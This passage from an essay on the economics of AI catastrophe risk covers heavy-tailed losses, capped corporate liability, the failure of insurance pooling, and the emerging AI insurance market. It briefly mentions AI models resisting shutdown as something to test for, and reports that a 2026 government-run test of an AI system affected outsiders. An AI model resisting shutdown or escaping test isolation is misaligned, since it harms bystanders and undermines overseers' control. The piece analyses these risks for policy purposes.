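Weitzman's third step carries over to AI because people know even less about the scale of AI disasters than about the climate, and in his model fewer observations mean a heavier tail. But the model also assumes a prior in which the probability of very large scales shrinks only as a power law. He acknowledges that a prior that shrinks faster makes the limit finite, though possibly very large. The heavy tail therefore comes partly from the assumed prior, and there is too little data on AI disasters to correct it.

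The infinite result doesn't carry over, because a death toll has a ceiling, but the dependence on λ does, even in a model with no tail. With a λ of 100, the same formula implies that people would give up 83% of a year's consumption to remove a 5% chance of extinction, the median estimate in the survey of AI researchers, and 28% to remove a 0.38% chance, the superforecasters' estimate. Disagreement about this probability changes the answer by a factor of three, even without any disagreement about the tail index.

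Nordhaus's point about policy matters even more for AI, because no amount of spending can eliminate the risk. If a policy lowered the chance of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, the formula would justify spending about 10% of a year's consumption on it. A government needs to know how much a particular measure, such as testing whether models resist shutdown, reduces the risk, and it can't learn that from a heavier tail or a higher estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

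Pindyck's result is also a reason not to treat heavy tails as the cautious assumption for AI. Suppose two models agree on the chance that an AI disaster kills at least a million people, but one has a heavier tail. That model makes disasters that kill billions more likely, but it may make those that kill a few million less likely. A government that cares mainly about extinction should plan around the heavier-tailed model, but one that also has to prepare hospitals and power grids can't neglect the lighter-tailed one.

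### Are AI's losses capped?

In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb recommends many small, cheap trials over one large plan, but only if the gains are large and the errors are "small or harmless". He writes that research gains are heavy-tailed, and that one trial in 1,000 may produce half of the total benefit. He also points out that errors make planes crash and buildings collapse. Some people still draw the opposite lesson from his work, that society should run as many experiments as possible because nobody can predict which will succeed.

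An example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose each trial costs 1 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 2,000. The average profit is 1 per trial, so Taleb's advice to run as many trials as possible is right. If each trial also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ruin, a thousand trials carry a 1% chance of ruin and 100,000 trials carry a 63% chance. The same advice is then dangerous, although any single trial looks almost the same.

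Many uses of AI have limited losses. A shop that tries a chatbot for customer service can withdraw it, usually with nothing worse than some refunds and embarrassment. That limit is less reliable for highly capable agents. The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 affected outsiders, even though a government safety institute ran it. Stronger isolation of test systems would do more to make experiments convex in Taleb's sense than better predictions of which experiments will succeed.

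As Manheim argued, a company's losses are capped even where society's aren't. Suppose a firm worth $10 billion has a project with a 99% chance of earning $1 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The firm can lose only what it owns, so on average it gains about $0.9 billion while society loses about $9 billion. Liability insurance could close part of this gap, because the firm would pay premiums that reflect damage it couldn't cover.

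### When pooling makes risk worse

Insurance depends on pooling. An insurer can't predict whether a particular house will burn down, but it can predict the average loss over 10,000 houses, so it can cover them all with modest reserves. Pooling can fail when losses are heavy-tailed, even if they are independent.

Take two independent losses from the same power law with tail index α. Their sum is very large almost only when one of them is, so for a high level x the sum exceeds x about twice as often as a single loss does. Now let two policyholders share the total equally. Each pays more than x when the sum exceeds 2x. That happens with probability

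2 · C · (2x)^(−α) = 2^(1−α) · C · x^(−α),

so pooling multiplies the chance of a very large loss per policy by 2^(1−α). With n policies the factor is n^(1−α).

| Tail index | Chance of a very large loss per policy, 2 policies | 100 policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2 | Half as high | A hundredth as high |

Sharing losses reduces the chance of a large loss far more when tails are thin than when they are heavy. If losses are independent and exponential with a mean of 1, a policyholder's chance of losing more than 10 falls from about 1 in 22,000 alone to about 1 in 23 million when two policyholders split their losses equally.

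Insurers limit what they will pay on each policy, so the worst case is bounded and pooling works with enough policies, though the number needed may be unrealistic. Suppose the limit is a million times the smallest loss. For the average payout to have a standard error of 10%, an insurer needs about 600 independent losses if the tail index α is 2, but about 33,000 if it is 0.5. The part of any loss above the limit is also uninsured, and would make up most of the damage if α were below 1.

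### The market for AI insurance

AI losses may not be independent either. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model developers, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Pooling can't remove the risk from such a shared fault, as in Nagaraj and Lee's result.

Trout and colleagues warn that insurers already carry much of this risk without having priced it. Most of it comes from "silent" cover, which means ordinary cyber, professional or general liability policies that were not designed for AI agents. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the gap suggests that underwriters are too confident.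 Past claims are little help in pricing the risk, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months.

Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that in 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard terms for American insurers, released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims. Several large insurers have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. National Law Review compares this with the early years of cyber insurance, when policies that didn't mention cyber risk gave way first to exclusions and then to dedicated policies, and notes that some insurers already sell cover for AI.

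When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in 2026, it warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. It added that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities at a reasonable price, or at all. Companies have legal reasons to list remote dangers in such documents, so the warning is better evidence that Anthropic doesn't expect to find enough insurance than that a catastrophe is likely.

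Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about ordinary losses. They think cover could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers share incident data, agree on standards and test AI systems directly instead of waiting for claims. The corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that market. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude for now the risks they can't insure, such as failures at the developers that supply the models. That is sensible for an insurer, but it leaves companies without cover for the shared faults that could cause losses for all of them at once.

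Other arrangements have been proposed for disasters on the scale of a whole society. Frontier developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens. Governments could cover losses above some level. Each would spread a bounded loss over more people. A government can also borrow against future taxes, so a government backstop makes most sense for disasters that the state survives.

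None of them helps with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. The same problem limits a test proposed by the economist Tyler Cowen, in which people who predict an AI catastrophe would back their predictions with financial trades. As the Hindustan Times article notes, such trades can work for milder harms, and fear of AI-enabled hacking has already helped raise the price of cybersecurity shares. But a calm market is weak evidence against extinction, because a trader who correctly predicted it would have no use for the winnings.

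Insurers can still reduce risks they can't cover. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want similar standards for AI agents. If a standard halved the frequency of disasters of every size, it would halve the expected loss whether α was 0.5 or 2, and it would work even where pooling made things worse.
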